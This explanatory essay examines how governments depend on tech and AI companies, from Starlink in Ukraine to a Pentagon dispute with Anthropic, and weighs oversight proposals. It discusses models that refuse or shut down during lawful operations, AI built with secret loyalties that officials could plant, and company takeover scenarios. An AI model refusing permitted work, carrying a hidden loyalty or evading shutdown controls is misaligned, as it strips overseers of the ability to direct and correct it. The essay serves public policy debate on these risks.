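The concentration of the AI industry in a few companies can help or hurt a government, depending on where those companies are. The United States can restrict much of the world's supply of AI chips by regulating Nvidia. A country with no such company has few alternatives if an American supplier, or the American government, cuts it off.

**Starlink in Ukraine** is the best-documented case of a government at war depending on one company. Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, began working in Ukraine within days of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Ukraine's army came to use it to coordinate units, direct artillery and fly drones. By April 2025 Ukraine had about 50,000 Starlink terminals, while Eutelsat, a European competitor, had fewer than 1,000 there.

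In September 2022 Ukraine asked Musk to provide Starlink coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea for a sea drone attack on Russia's fleet. Musk refused, later saying he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian advance in September 2022. According to its sources, troops lost contact with one another and an attempt to surround the town of Beryslav stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is right, Musk affected a battle in a country where he held no office.

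Governments responded partly by paying for the service. The Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink in Ukraine in 2023, and Poland pays for many terminals. Contracts make it harder for a company to withdraw, but they also give the paying government some control. Reuters reported that in February 2025 American negotiators raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine to sign a minerals deal. Musk denied the report. Whether or not the threat was real, Ukraine had to worry about both the company and the government that regulates it.

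Cloud computing can create similar dependence. In September 2025 Microsoft stopped providing some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after The Guardian reported that Israel was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The unit had reportedly already moved the recordings elsewhere. Withdrawing a service is much less effective if the customer can take its data to a competitor.

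The American government depends on SpaceX too. During a quarrel in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the Dragon spacecraft, which the United States used to take astronauts to the space station, but he took this back within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials later reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that the government could not do without most of them. Musk could not easily replace the government as a customer either, and he needed its permission to launch rockets.

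### Dependence that nobody planned

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) considers how a company could accumulate power without outsiders noticing. It focuses on internal deployment, in which a company makes an AI system available only within its own organisation. A company that used its newest models to automate its research and extend its lead would have less reason to share them with customers, and governments might not know what those models could do.

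Stix and colleagues warn that this could disrupt democratic institutions gradually or abruptly. This could happen even if nobody at the company wanted political power. A ministry might buy the company's AI because it was the best available, and the company might keep its newest models private to stay ahead of competitors. Over time, the ministry could become unable to manage without the company's AI.

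Suppose a tax agency starts using an AI system to assess returns. In the first year it could change supplier within three months, because its staff still know how to do the work. Five years later most of those staff have left, the agency has redesigned its records around the system, and changing supplier would take two years. The company could now demand much better terms by threatening to withdraw the system, even though it has not grown and nobody intended this.

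The Pentagon's withdrawal from Claude gives a rough idea of how much it now depends on any one AI company. It gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and was replacing them with models from companies at a fairly similar level. If Anthropic had been years ahead, the military would have had to accept much worse systems or give in. The government's interest in Mythos suggests that even a lead in a single field can improve a company's bargaining position.

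The states where AI companies operate can exclude them from contracts, limit their exports, fine them and investigate them, and governments have taken control of companies as large as Yukos and Ant Group from their owners. But no AI company has yet had the kind of lead that the takeover scenarios assume, or been caught secretly building an armed force. The events of 2026 can't show whether governments could still control a company that had such a lead or such a force.

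### Oversight that officials could misuse

The powers that would help a government stop a company from taking over could also help officials take over. Inspectors who can examine a company's models might find a secret loyalty, but a corrupt official could use the same access to plant one. A law that lets the government commandeer AI in an emergency could help it act against an executive with a private army, but officials could also use the law to make a developer remove its model's limits on domestic surveillance.

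Critics of the Washington ruling fear that it makes this easier. Seventeen former national security officials asked the full court in October to reconsider the ruling, warning that it would let any administration punish companies that fell out of favour. They also argued that no developer could promise to keep its safeguards if the Pentagon could exclude it over one that officials disliked, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

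The opposing view is that private executives shouldn't decide what an elected government's armed forces may lawfully do. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement for the America First Policy Institute, argues that the military faces uncertainty when it relies on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. On this view, a company can turn down the work but should not keep a veto after accepting it. The Washington majority similarly worried that an AI model with too many restrictions might shut down and cause an important operation to fail, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*.

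Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, so a company's veto has little democratic basis. But that veto might also be one of the last obstacles to a president who no longer intended to submit to elections. Most proposals therefore try to avoid giving either the president or the company the final say.

**Using several suppliers** does more to protect a government from a company than to protect the public from the government. Suppose there are eight suppliers, and each independently has a 70% chance of refusing a particular request. The chance that all eight refuse is 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so there is about a 94% chance that at least one will agree. That helps a government that needs AI to defend the country, but it also helps officials who want to track the president's opponents. Multiple suppliers protect against misuse by officials only if all of them must observe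 the same limits.

**Law-following models**, which Forethought and Cotra both favour, could provide such limits. They would in principle meet the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses", because they would refuse only illegal orders. But a model would sometimes have to decide what is legal during an operation, when officials would least want a delay. It would also allow anything legislators had not yet banned, including some of the surveillance that worried Amodei. Congress could reduce both problems by specifying which military uses of AI are illegal and which refusals a supplier may build in.

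**Shutdown controls**, which OpenAI supports, would let people stop an AI system that had become dangerous. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, considers technical "kill switches" redundant. A single official who controlled them could also turn off the systems that opponents, journalists or the courts were using. Requiring officials in different branches of government to agree would make that harder, but it would also slow the response to a real emergency.

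**Giving legislatures and courts access** to AI models and to information about companies' internal systems would help them check both companies and the executive. Under the voluntary testing scheme, the NSA examines models that its own parent department may want to buy. If legislators had their own technical staff and access to the same models, they could look for hidden loyalties or test whether a model would help with an illegal order. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies might share information about their internal systems with government agencies in return for energy and better security. If only the executive received that information, the legislature and courts would still know very little about the companies.

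Lin could reject the claim that Anthropic had a way into the military's systems because Anthropic gave her technical evidence that the government did not rebut. She had that evidence because the company and the government were on opposite sides. If an executive and a president were cooperating to remove a model's limits, neither would have a reason to bring evidence of it to court. Judges would then depend on a whistleblower or independent experts with access to the model.
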